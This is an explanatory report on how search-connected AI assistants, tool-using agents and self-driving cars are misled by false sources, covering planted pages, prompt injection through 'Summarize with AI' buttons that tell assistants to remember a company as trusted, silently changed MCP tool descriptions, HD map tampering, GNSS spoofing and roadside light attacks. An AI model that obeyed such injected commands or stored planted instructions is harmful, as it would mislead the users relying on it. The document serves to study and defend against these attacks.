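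The attack succeeded less often when GPT-4.1-mini searched more. It worked 74% of the time when the model could choose when to stop, up to a limit of nine searches, and 37% of the time when it had to make all nine. But the false page appeared only in the first search, so every later search added other pages without repeating it. On the real web, the same page can appear in many searches, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found with Reddit threads.

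Tests from 2026 show that stronger models still have the problem. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 questions that they could answer only by combining records. One asked which supplier had a valid safety certificate and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two sets of records led to the right answer, though no single document stated it. *DRNOISE* then added one ordinary-looking document that named the wrong supplier. Accuracy fell from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 82% to 16% for GPT-5.4 and from 89% to 1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

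The agents had often found the true records but didn't check the direct statement against them. The paper includes a simple model of why this happens. Suppose an agent needs m more steps to refute a false claim, and before each step it has a chance s of settling for the answer it already has. It then gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 20% and m = 5 (invented values), that is 67%. The agent could have refuted the claim every time by continuing to search, and a larger search allowance wouldn't help, because the agent stops before using it. The benchmark is deliberately hard, because the agent has to piece together the true answer while the false one is stated directly. On the web, some page often states the true answer directly too.

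Bi and colleagues had ten agents answer 120 shopping questions while fake pages promoted invented brands. They kept the number of fake pages the same but made the pages more sophisticated in three stages. The pages first made bare claims, then worked the claims into buying guides and reviews, and finally backed them with apparent certifications, test reports and user ratings. The table shows how often some of the agents recommended a fake brand after seeing it, with and without a warning in the prompt about manipulated pages.

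| Agent | Bare claim: no warning / warning | Guide or review: no warning / warning | Apparent proof: no warning / warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% / 17% | 39% / 20% | 52% / 33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33% / 33% | 48% / 49% | 47% / 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% / 11% | 32% / 24% | 36% / 19% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% / 34% | 50% / 48% | 61% / 39% |

Even a mild endorsement such as "worth considering" counted as a recommendation. Each figure is based on at most 120 questions, so small differences between agents may be due to chance. The warning helped Claude and Kimi a lot but barely helped GPT-5.6-sol. Across all ten agents, it raised how often they found independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. It also made the answers slightly less useful and increased the use of tokens, the units of text developers pay for, by about a quarter.

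Models can be misled by falsehoods that they recognise when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues kept only misleading documents that five models had all identified as false. They then exposed research agents running on three of those models, as well as Gemini Deep Research, to these documents. On average, one misleading document raised the share of reports with the false conclusion from zero to 55%. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes a similar gap. When asked directly, nearly all the models tested identified a planted search snippet as fake in at least 98% of trials, yet GPT-5.4 almost never caught the planted text while carrying out a ranking task. To catch such falsehoods, a model evidently has to treat checking as part of its task, even when the user has asked only for a recommendation.

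None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the models that coped well with two versions of a Wikipedia page. The rates also apply only when a bad page is among the results, and how often that happens depends on the question. Dong and colleagues collected 8,933 highly ranked results for realistic questions and found that 4.3% came from content farms, which mass-produce shallow articles, or from similar sites. They also let a small model search the web for 1,000 health questions, without planting any pages. Its yes-or-no answer changed on 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

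### False facts and hidden commands

The manipulated pages described so far all contain false statements. In prompt injection, a page contains a command to the AI system, for example to ignore the user's request and praise a certain product. The command may be in text that human visitors can't see. Prompt injection works by getting the model to follow an instruction, rather than to treat a false statement as true.

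Developers have a clearer defence against commands on web pages than against false information. A web page has no legitimate reason to give the assistant orders, so developers can train the model to ignore them. But the assistant searches web pages for facts, so it can't be trained to ignore those.

The results in SafeSearch fit this difference between false facts and hidden commands. When GPT-4.1-mini worked as a research agent, false facts succeeded in 77% of cases and hidden commands in 9%. GPT-5 followed none of the commands when it chose its own searches, but other kinds of unreliable page still misled it. Resistance to commands depends on the system's design as well as on training. When GPT-4.1-mini answered from a single search, commands succeeded 89% of the time, nearly as often as false facts (97%). The research agent may have done better because its intermediate steps reduce each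 page to findings and drop the command.

Some companies have tried to market themselves by giving commands to visitors' AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found such commands in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company "as a trusted source" or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count includes attempts whether or not they changed any recommendations.

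These commands target the assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. A false web page affects an answer only when a search returns it, but a stored instruction can bias later answers regardless of the search results, until someone finds and deletes it.

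## False map data, positions and traffic reports

Outsiders could falsify a vehicle's map, the satellite signals that help place it on the map, or reports of traffic ahead. Unlike an assistant reading a web page, the vehicle can compare its map with the road, but its sensors can't fully check any of these three sources.

### The path from survey to planner

In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from the USENIX VehicleSec symposium, Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate changes to HD maps. They assume the attacker has no access to the car's internal computers. The attacker doesn't need that access, because many parties handle the map data before the car downloads it.

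| Step | What happens | Who could make the data false |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Sensor cars record the street, and staff turn the recordings into a map | Staff, contractors, or someone who paints false markings on the street |
| Reports from cars and phones | Software combines many reports to find changes | Anyone who can send false reports or alter what passing cars detect |
| Open maps | Volunteers edit a public map such as OpenStreetMap, which some HD maps use | Anyone who edits the public map |
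| Provider | A company or agency merges the data and stores the master copy | An insider, an intruder or a compromised supplier |
| Download | Servers send updates to the cars | Someone who controls a server or the update route |
| Driving | The planning software combines the map with the car's position and live traffic data | Someone who transmits false satellite signals or traffic reports |

A false lane in the provider's master copy would reach every car that downloads it. How long the error lasts depends on how often the provider updates that layer of the map. Sato and colleagues quote industry figures showing that providers update the three-dimensional base model every few weeks or months, lanes and signs every few days or weeks, and traffic data in real time. A false wall in the base model could mislead cars for months, while a false traffic jam would spread at once but might disappear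 within minutes.

Sato and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which let a car check who issued an update and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature doesn't help if the data was already false when the provider signed it, whether that data came from a survey, crowd reports or an open map.

The researchers classify attacks by the part of the map the attacker changes and predict how each would affect the car. False lanes and centre lines would put the car in the wrong lane, and false speed limits would cause unsafe acceleration or braking. A reversed lane direction would produce a wrong route, and a missing or altered sign would make the car misapply traffic rules. Moving a sign or changing the base model could also make the car misjudge its own position. The researchers based these predictions on how driving software uses each layer and tested only one of them. They cite no real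 case of HD map tampering. Their example of harm, a fatal drive onto a collapsed bridge, involved inaccurate navigation data.

### Widening one lane

For their experiment, the researchers used a map of Nishi-Shinjuku in Tokyo. They loaded it into Autoware, an open-source driving system, and ran the car in a simulator called AWSIM. They widened a single 57-metre stretch of lane at an intersection. The real lane was about 3 metres wide and the car 1.895 metres, so a car in the middle had

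(3.0 − 1.895) / 2 ≈ 0.55 metres

to spare on each side. The researchers treated a shift of more than 0.5 metres as unsafe.

| Lane width in the false map | Shift in the planned path | Shift in the path driven |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | Car stopped early |

The shift is the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths when you follow both from start to finish. Each extra half metre of width moved the planned path by about a quarter of a metre, which is expected if the software aims for the middle of a lane widened on one side. The smallest change was borderline, since at five fixed points along the lane, the planned path exceeded the 0.5-metre limit only when the lane was wider than 4 metres.

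At 5 metres, the planned path was so unrealistic that the car stopped before its destination. Crudely false map data can therefore make a car stop instead of swerve. When the false map also included a centre line, the car followed it closely.

The experiment shows that Autoware's planning software relied on the false lane, but not that a real car would leave its lane. Real cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, and Sato and colleagues say these sensors may compensate for some false map data. They expect tampering to matter more in snow or where lane markings have worn away. The researchers edited their own copy of the map, so the study doesn't show how hard it would be to insert a false lane into a provider's map.

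### False satellite positions

Satellite receivers calculate their position from timing signals. The signals are weak, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to produce a false position (spoofing). Spoofing can mislead a car even if its map is perfect, because the car then looks up the wrong part of the map.

To guard against this, the software keeps its own estimate of where the car is. Wheel and inertial sensors measure how far the car has moved and turned, and the software uses this to predict the new position. Small errors add up, so the software corrects the prediction with satellite readings and with lidar scans matched to landmarks in the HD map. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, describe the usual method, a Kalman filter. In one dimension it works like this:

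new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

Here x is the predicted position, z is the new reading, and P and R are their uncertainties, each the square of a typical error. The larger P is, the more weight the reading gets. The filter treats a reading as an outlier, and discards or discounts it, if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.84

Suppose the prediction and the reading each have a typical error of 10 cm. The filter then rejects any reading more than about 28 cm from the prediction, so a false position two metres away has no effect. But if the prediction's typical error grows to one metre, the filter accepts readings almost two metres away and gives them 99% of the weight. A false reading 1.5 metres to the side then moves the estimate nearly the whole distance. Because the filter treats that reading as precise, its estimated error shrinks again, and it rejects the correct lidar position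 as an outlier.

Shen and colleagues found this "take-over effect" in the positioning software of Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The cross-checks usually worked. Even in an analysis of the most that spoofing could achieve, 71% of results moved the position estimate by less than 50 cm, and pushing the car off the road required more than 90 cm. But an attack that exploited periods when the filter's estimate was uncertain would have sent the car off the road at least 97% of the time on each of the six recorded drives, given two minutes and the best settings for each drive. With settings chosen beforehand, the average success rate was 84%.

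These figures come from recordings and assume an attacker who follows the car and tracks its position precisely. They are six years old, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a robotaxi today. The mechanism does suggest that a stale map could make spoofing easier, because lidar matching works less well when the map is outdated, which could make the filter's position estimate uncertain more often.

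The Iran war brought spoofing to places where robotaxis operate. In March 2026, phones in the United Arab Emirates showed their users at sea or in cities hundreds of kilometres away, according to Dawn's *Ships on land and cars in the sea* (2026). An analyst said the disruption probably came from defences against Iranian drones and missiles. Interference also affected about half the ships in the area, or about a thousand. Many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, which is easy to jam or spoof (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, 2026).

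The robotaxi company Autogo began commercial service in Abu Dhabi on 13 March, during the disruption. A director at its parent company told The National (2026) that the cars compare GPS with cameras and lidar, discard false signals and continue on the remaining sensors. During a reporter's ride, the safety officer never touched the wheel. This evidence is encouraging, but it consists of a company's account and one ride. A false position hundreds of kilometres from the true one is also the easiest kind to reject.

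A false position that drifts slowly is much harder to detect. If a spoofer shifts it by 10 cm each second, the error reaches two metres in 20 seconds, although no single reading looks wrong. Wheel and inertial sensors may not reveal the drift, because their own error could be larger. If that error is 1% of the distance travelled, their estimate could be three metres off after the same 20 seconds in a car moving at 15 metres per second. All these numbers are invented.

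Newer detectors therefore track how the mismatch changes over time. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) compared the movement implied by satellite readings with the car's own measurements of its movement. On two of three real-world datasets, the detector scored 0.95 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. On one dataset it caught both attacks within four readings of their start, though two attacks are too few to establish a typical delay.

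An attacker can also make the false satellite track fit the road network and the car's real movements. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes checking whether the manoeuvre implied by the track, such as a turn, matches what the cameras show. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that disrupts landmark matching by injecting false points into the lidar scan. It also presents a defence using inertial sensors, which detected the resulting errors with over 90% accuracy.

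So attackers can falsify several of the readings that the filter compares, but they would generally have to falsify more than one in a consistent way. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress that a false reading is dangerous only if it survives this comparison and the later stages of the software. A laboratory test that fools one sensor doesn't show that the false reading would survive them.

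### False traffic jams

Navigation services infer traffic speeds from the phones of people on the road. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert publicised a demonstration in which he pulled a handcart of 99 phones through Berlin. All were running Google Maps navigation, and each had its own Google account and SIM card, according to Android Authority. Google Maps registered a crowd of slow-moving users and marked the street as congested, which would divert other drivers (9to5Google). Google did not comment officially at the time, but Android Authority quoted a Google Maps engineer who believed the trick was possible.

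Employees of the Swiss retailer Digitec repeated it. They walked back and forth with 43 phones for more than five minutes, and nothing happened. When colleagues brought more phones, a nearby crossing turned red on the map while the group stood chatting and only a few cars passed. The number of phones evidently mattered, at least on that street.

According to MobyGeek's *How Google Maps Recognizes And Shows Traffic Jams On Its Map*, a single car passing Weckert's cart at normal speed was enough to clear the false jam. If that is right, the service did more than average the speeds, because 99 phones moving at 4 km/h and one car at 50 km/h still average less than 5 km/h. Giving extra weight to the fast car makes sense, because no car can drive at 50 km/h through a real jam. This safeguard depends on other cars passing, so it works better on busy streets than on quiet ones, and a false jam can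 weaken it by diverting drivers.

MobyGeek also reports that Google seemed to ignore phones that weren't moving. This is hard to reconcile with the Digitec crossing, which turned red while the group was standing still, unless the service was using their earlier movements. No later public test seems to show whether Google Maps still behaves this way. Attackers may not need a cart full of phones, because researchers have shown that software on one computer could imitate thousands of users of Waze, another navigation service. The researchers worked with the company on defences.

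A false traffic jam mainly delays vehicles. *Deceptive Directions* (Bedi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) simulated false jams and closures on the route from Chicago's O'Hare airport to downtown and measured the added travel time. Such a delay can matter a great deal to an ambulance. For a robotaxi, a false jam changes the route but not where the software thinks the lanes are, so it is much less likely to cause a crash than a false lane or position. A false emergency message telling robotaxis to stay out of an area would similarly keep them off streets they could otherwise use.

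### Maps built while driving

Supporters of map-light driving recommend that a car build its lane map from its cameras as it drives. Such a car has no stored lane data for an intruder to falsify, but someone at the roadside can interfere with what the cameras record.

Lou, Xu and colleagues found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that online map construction software tends to draw roads as symmetrical. They selected 100 places, such as forks, where one edge of the road turned away while the other stayed fairly straight. Without interference, one widely used model, MapTR, drew 31 as symmetrical, and another model made the same error at 60. Most roads in the training data are symmetrical, which probably contributes to the error.

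The researchers then simulated a bright flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside. They measured how often the planning software could no longer find a path to a valid destination, and how often it planned a path across the real edge of the road. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same scenes with one or two near-infrared lights, which people barely notice but some cameras detect. The table gives the results for MapTR.

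| Result | No attack | Flashlight | Patch | One or two infrared lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A destination becomes unreachable | 27% | 44% | 44% | 55% |
| A planned path crosses the road edge | 10% | 27% | 21% | 30% |

The second light helps because the software can often reconstruct a hidden turn from another edge it still detects. Across the three models Hu and colleagues tested, destinations became unreachable in 51% to 55% of scenes and unsafe paths appeared in 30% to 33%.

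Lou and colleagues also tested a real vehicle at eight places on closed roads. The flashlight made the software draw a turning road as straight at all eight places and the patch did so at seven, compared with one when there was no interference. Attacks meant to make a turn appear too early worked at three places with the flashlight and two with the patch. At night, only the flashlight attack that straightened the road worked. The researchers ran the mapping software on the recorded images afterwards, so these counts measure false maps rather than cars leaving the road.

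The infrared test was more limited. Hu and colleagues showed that the lights could distort maps made from a real vehicle's images, but did not report a success rate. The vehicle never exceeded 10 km/h, and its cameras had no filter to block infrared light. Such a filter would probably weaken the attack.

Adding lidar reduced the effect of Lou and colleagues' attacks but didn't remove it. Retraining MapTR on more asymmetrical roads cut the rate of unreachable destinations under attack by up to 11 percentage points and the rate of unsafe paths by up to 3. Even without an attacker, a passing vehicle that hid the start of a turn could also make the software draw the road as straight.

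Ordinary-looking shadows and wet patches can have similar effects. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for realistic scene changes that would mislead MapTR while the road layout stayed the same. Some of the altered images kept MapTR from detecting 57.7% of the road edges it would otherwise have found. Others created false edges, which made the planning software stop needlessly in 33% of cases.

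Standard defences try to remove unnatural noise from an image, so they work poorly against a plausible shadow. One filter recovered 81% of the edges hidden by ordinary image noise, but only 36% of those hidden by the realistic changes. Two AI judges rated 80% to 84% of the altered images as realistic, compared with at least 96% of the originals. Most of this evidence comes from digitally altered images, and finding the changes required full access to the mapping model. But in a small test on a closed road, rough chalk copies of the patterns also made the mapping software miss real road features or add false ones.

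When a car builds its map while driving, an attacker can target its camera instead of a shared map database. This limits the damage, because a false lane in the database can mislead a whole fleet, while a roadside light that fools the camera affects only the cars that pass it. Lou and colleagues found that the light's effect fades once a car has gone by. But far more people can reach a roadside than a map company's servers.

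An attack at one place can still affect cars elsewhere if cars upload the maps they build. Several companies combine these uploads into a shared map, and Lou and colleagues warn that a distorted upload could mislead every vehicle that uses the shared map. Waiting for a second car to confirm the change may not help, because every car that passes while the light is on could report the same false edge.

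## Behaviour that changes when the source updates

Even an accurate update to a source can cause a silent behaviour shift.

### What an accurate update can do

The change is often intended, as when a company replaces its leave policy. But the new policy might also rank high for questions about sick pay and displace the page that used to answer them, much as an added passage displaced the exception for part-time staff in the earlier example.

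Rebuilding the index can change the ranking even when the documents stay the same. If the software now splits documents into passages of 200 words instead of 500, a rule and its exception that used to share a passage may end up in separate ones, and the model may receive only one of them. A new encoder gives every passage a new vector, and so a new score for every question.

A new data format can make the software misread every record. If a road agency switches its speed field from miles to kilometres per hour, a 50 mph limit is recorded as 80, and software that still expects miles will read it as 80 mph.

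AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, also depend on descriptions of those tools. An agent's model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to call and what to send it. A tool's owner can rewrite its description at any time, and the agent may then use the tool differently for the same task.

A test passed with K_0 therefore becomes less informative as updates accumulate. If each weekly update changes 0.5% of an assistant's answers, chosen at random, about 23% of its test answers will have changed at least once after a year. Some will have improved, but the old test can't show which. It also can't show how the software handles a value that the source didn't contain at the time.

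Official reports describe two failures of this general kind in unusual detail, although neither involved an AI system.

### Flight 901

On 28 November 1979, Air New Zealand Flight 901 left Auckland for a sightseeing trip over Antarctica. The DC-10's navigation computer steered it along stored coordinates. The plane flew into Mount Erebus, a volcano near the American base at McMurdo, killing all 257 people on board.

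Captain Collins had plotted the route on his own maps the night before the flight. The last leg led down McMurdo Sound, the stretch of water beside Mount Erebus. About six hours before departure, airline staff changed that leg so that it led straight at the mountain. Nobody told the crew, according to New Zealand's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981).

The staff had arranged the change by word of mouth. Two weeks earlier, a captain back from the same tour had reported how far the route's end point was from a radio beacon at McMurdo. A manager gave the navigation section a mistaken impression of this report. The instruction to alter the coordinates was also oral, so there is no record of the reason for it, and nobody wrote to the despatch staff asking them to tell Collins.

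The change was arguably a correction, because the route the aviation regulator had approved passed over the volcano. That route cleared the mountain at the official minimum height of 16,000 feet. Earlier flights, however, had descended to about 1,500 feet in clear weather, which was safe over the Sound but not on the new track.

On the way south, the crew checked the navigation system at two landmarks and found it as accurate as ever. The checks showed the aircraft was following its stored route, but could not show that the last leg of that route had changed. Controllers at McMurdo, who also believed the route led down the Sound, invited the crew to descend to 1,500 feet. Near the mountain, low cloud over unbroken snow produced a whiteout, an illusion that hid the rising ground.

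Two official inquiries disagreed about the cause. Ron Chippindale, the chief inspector of air accidents, reported first. He acknowledged the changed route, but said the principal cause was the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area of poor visibility "when the crew was not certain of their position" (Fear of Landing's *The Mount Erebus Disaster*). He also faulted the descent below the minimum height (erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report*). The airline likewise argued that the aircraft would have cleared the mountain if the pilots had stayed above that height.

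Peter Mahon, the judge who led the New Zealand Royal Commission, listed ten factors and thought the accident would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. He concluded that the dominant cause was the airline changing the track without telling the crew, and he blamed incompetent procedures more than the people who made the mistake. He cleared the crew. He thought the minimum heights were unrealistic and that officials at the regulator knew pilots flew lower.

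The inquiries differ over whether the crew should have avoided the mountain anyway. But the minimum height protected the aircraft only if pilots kept to it. Pilots on this tour had stopped doing so, which caused no harm while the old coordinates were in the computer.

### The CrowdStrike content file

CrowdStrike sells security software, called a sensor, that watches computers for signs of an attack. The company updates the sensor with new releases, and between releases it sends out content files that list patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these files as configuration data, not code.

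In February 2024 a new release added a method for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The method's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first, because every content file had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts anything, so the sensor didn't have to read the missing value.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file that did specify something for the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist, past the end of its list in memory. Because the sensor runs partly in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine, and millions of machines went down. By 29 July about 99% of sensors were back online.

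CrowdStrike's feature had passed its release tests and a stress test, and several earlier content files had worked on customers' machines. But all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the program that checked the new file before release wrongly assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. Each sensor release also goes through Microsoft's certification tests, which use the newest content files available that day. The certification therefore covers the sensor only with those files, and the file that crashed it came five months after the release.

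CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks and now releases content files in stages.

### What carries over to AI systems

Flight 901's computer followed fixed coordinates. CrowdStrike's sensor includes machine-learning models, but the company says the content files are separate from them. So neither case shows how a language model reacts to an update.

The way people handled the change carries over to AI systems. Both organisations took less care in altering data that a trusted system would act on than they would have taken in altering the system itself. Repeated success with the old data also gave false confidence, because the earlier Antarctic flights and content files had never exposed the danger.

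The effects of a source update are harder to check in AI systems. A crashed computer is obvious, and the same coordinates always produce the same route on an unchanged map. An assistant sounds as confident after its answer changes as it did before. It may also answer the same question differently when nothing has changed, so a different answer doesn't prove that a source was updated.

### Do answers drift from day to day?

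Studies of search-connected assistants usually measure the overlap between two answers, meaning the number of sources both cite divided by the number at least one cites. If two answers cite ten sources each and share five, their overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

For *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 consumer questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity every day for about eight weeks, with some gaps. From one day to the next, the cited sources overlapped by 34% to 42% on average, depending on the subject. The overlap was similar, at 32% to 43%, when the researchers repeated the same questions within 24 hours, so most of the apparent change from day to day was noise.

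The two sets of data are not perfectly comparable. The brands named in the answers overlapped less between runs within 24 hours (33% to 48%) than from day to day (45% to 59%), which the passing of time can't explain. But other evidence also points to a lot of noise. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 responses from three assistants over four days in July 2026. Two answers to an identical request put a different item first 32% of the time, however much time separated the runs. Even when two ChatGPT answers came from the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists differed somewhat.

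A daily turnover figure alone is therefore weak evidence of drift. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) reports a 67% change in cited pages between 5 and 6 June, based on only 41 pairs of answers.

AI citations drift over weeks. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked 651 questions about American home internet every day for 90 days. They split the period into two-week windows and measured how much of the variation in citations between pages of the same website was shared by two windows. Noise alone would reduce this share by the same amount however far apart the windows were, so a steady fall as the gap between windows grows indicates real change.

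| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared variation after two weeks | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Shared variation after ten weeks | 14% | 29% | 0% |

Within a single window, 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable. The Perplexity figures are the least reliable, because Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. The study used small models through the companies' APIs, so the consumer products may drift at a different rate. It also can't separate changes on the web from changes in the search tools. An assistant can cite new pages while giving the same correct answer, so the figures overstate how much the answers changed.

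### Tools whose descriptions change

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common way to connect agents to outside tools. An MCP server offers the tools and supplies their descriptions. The user often approves a tool only once. *ETDI* (2025) points out that the software on the user's side typically doesn't check the full definition again after approval, and according to *MCP-38* (2026), it doesn't alert the user if the definition changes.

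Even well-meant changes to an agent's tools can make it perform worse. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 201 tasks using tools from 123 servers. A language model then revised the tools over several rounds, with instructions to keep the original functions working, and the agents repeated the tasks. After five rounds, GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 on a ten-point scale and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, or about 14% each. Claude Opus 4.6 fell only 5%. Updates to tool descriptions were among the most harmful revisions, lowering scores by 0.81 points on average.

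In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted either a name or a station code, and its description was revised to add that another tool could look up the code. The addition was accurate and meant to help. Before the revision, the agent had searched all trains between the two cities. Afterwards, it looked up one station code for each city and searched only between those two stations, and its score fell from perfect to 5.

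The size of these losses is uncertain. The researchers selected tasks that suited the original tools and that agents had already tried with them, so almost any revision was likely to lower scores somewhat. They also tested real, older versions of 50 servers, and GPT-5.4 scored 12% lower on those than on the current versions. Scores therefore fell with older tools as well as newer ones, which suggests that much of the loss comes from a mismatch between the tasks and the tools.

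Liu and colleagues traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that 55% of the original tools had been modified or withdrawn by the latest version. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that about 41% had at least one silent change, such as a rewritten description under the same name. These included 370 servers that had moved to a different host. Most of these moves were surely routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

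*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found much slower change. Only 3.3% of servers altered their registry description within 30 days, and three quarters of the entries with enough observations didn't change at all over 89 days. The results are compatible, because Kraishan looked only at servers with more than one version and covered up to eleven months. Both studies measured the short blurb about each server. The registry doesn't record the tool descriptions that agents read, so its data can't show how often those change.

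A tool's behaviour can also change while its description and version number stay the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saved the responses of 59 real tools to a set of test requests and repeated the requests over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their recorded versions had not changed.

Researchers have shown in the lab that a tool's owner can win a user's approval and then swap in a harmful description. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no openly harmful instructions in tool descriptions, though the scan would miss disguised ones. The best-documented real attack changed a tool's code rather than its description, so a warning about changed descriptions would not have caught it. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, an email tool called postmark-mcp was harmless for 15 versions and began stealing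 users' emails in the next one. The email company Postmark said the package was an impostor (The Hacker News (2025)).

### Separating the source from the model

When answers change, an operator needs to know whether the source, the model or chance caused the change. The operator can find out by changing one thing at a time, which requires a snapshot of the old source and a fixed version of the model.

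| Comparison | Model | Source | What the changed answers reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical runs | Old both times | Old snapshot both times | Noise |
| New source | Old both times | Old snapshot, then new | Source and noise |
| New model | Old, then new | Old snapshot both times | Model and noise |

Suppose the operator uses 400 questions for each comparison. Between the two snapshots 24 answers change (6%), and between identical runs 8 change (2%). Taken together, 32 of 800 answers changed, or 4%. The standard test divides the difference by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

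z = (0.06 − 0.02) / √(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.9

If the new snapshot had no effect, a gap this large would appear only about four times in a thousand. The update therefore probably changed some answers, with a best estimate of about 4% and a margin of error of nearly three percentage points.

This formula assumes that the two comparisons use different questions. When both use the same 400 questions, the operator should count only those whose answer changed in one comparison and not the other. Here, z is then between 2.8 and 4.0, depending on how many of the 8 noisy questions are also among the 24.

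The test quickly loses power as noise increases. If 32% of answers differ between identical runs, as with the first items in the study by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, and 36% differ between snapshots, the gap is still four points but z is only about 1.2. The operator would need roughly 2,200 questions per comparison to have a good chance of detecting the gap. Reducing the noise takes less work, for instance by scoring only the fact that matters in each answer and not the wording.

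Changed answers may be better or worse, so someone has to grade all 24. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough, because if 12 answers went from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, accuracy would stay the same and the operator would miss 12 new errors.

A random set of questions can also miss a narrow change. If an update affects one question in a thousand, a set of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no affected questions. Testers can reduce this risk by listing the documents that changed and writing extra questions about them. CrowdStrike would have needed this kind of test, with a real value in the 21st field.

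An operator that changes the model and the source together should test the new pair as well, because the new model might follow a passage that the old one ignored. The snapshot should include everything that affects retrieval, such as the encoder, how the software splits documents, and the tool descriptions.

An operator can save the pages that an assistant retrieved and supply them again later, even though the live web keeps changing. Chen and Koudas did something similar when they had models rank products repeatedly. They scored the agreement between rankings, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. With fixed product descriptions, the model behind ChatGPT scored 0.75 and the one behind Gemini 0.89. With live search, the scores were 0.56 and 0.76. Search therefore accounted for only part of the variation, since the rankings also differed when the evidence was the same every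 time.

### Many systems, one source

Suppose 100 companies each run an assistant that gives a dangerous answer on 1% of days because of an error in its source. If every company has its own source and the errors are independent, an average of one assistant fails per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they all use the same source, the average is still one per day, but all 100 fail on the same 1% of days.

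This matters most when the systems are meant to back one another up. A second assistant that reads the same index will probably repeat the first one's error, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The controllers of Flight 901 could have been an independent check on the crew, but they had the old route in mind too. Simultaneous failures also strain repair staff, as CrowdStrike's customers found when many of their machines went down at once.

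Some AI systems share sources more than others. Every car in a robotaxi fleet may use the same map, and every agent connected to an MCP server gets that server's changes. Search assistants share less. In *Scoring With the Engine*, the pages that different assistants cited for the same question on the same day overlapped by less than 1%, compared with 33% for the same assistant on consecutive days. A single bad page is therefore more likely to mislead many users of one assistant than users of all of them.

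Different pages can still repeat the same error. If ten websites copy a false telephone number from one press release, three assistants could cite three different pages and all give the wrong number. Counting shared pages would then make the assistants look independent when they weren't.

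## Filtering and outvoting false documents

To defend against planted documents, an operator can limit who adds text to the index, filter search results, stop one passage from influencing how the model reads another, and trace a wrong answer back to the text that caused it. Researchers have paid little attention to keeping false text out of the index. Xu and colleagues counted 42 papers on attacks that start in the stored documents but only four on defences that work there, and two of those four trace false answers after they occur.

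### Who may add documents, and under what name

A company can allow only named staff to add pages to the index. It can also put text written by outsiders, such as support tickets, in a separate index that the assistant searches only for some questions. These are ordinary access rules, which may be why few researchers study them. They don't stop insiders, and they don't help an assistant that searches the open web.

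Records of origin help once a document is in the index. Xu and colleagues describe Proof-Carrying Answers, a design that uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence. Such a record can show where the evidence came from, but not whether it is true. The system also has to create the record itself, because an attacker controls everything written in the document, including its claimed date and author.

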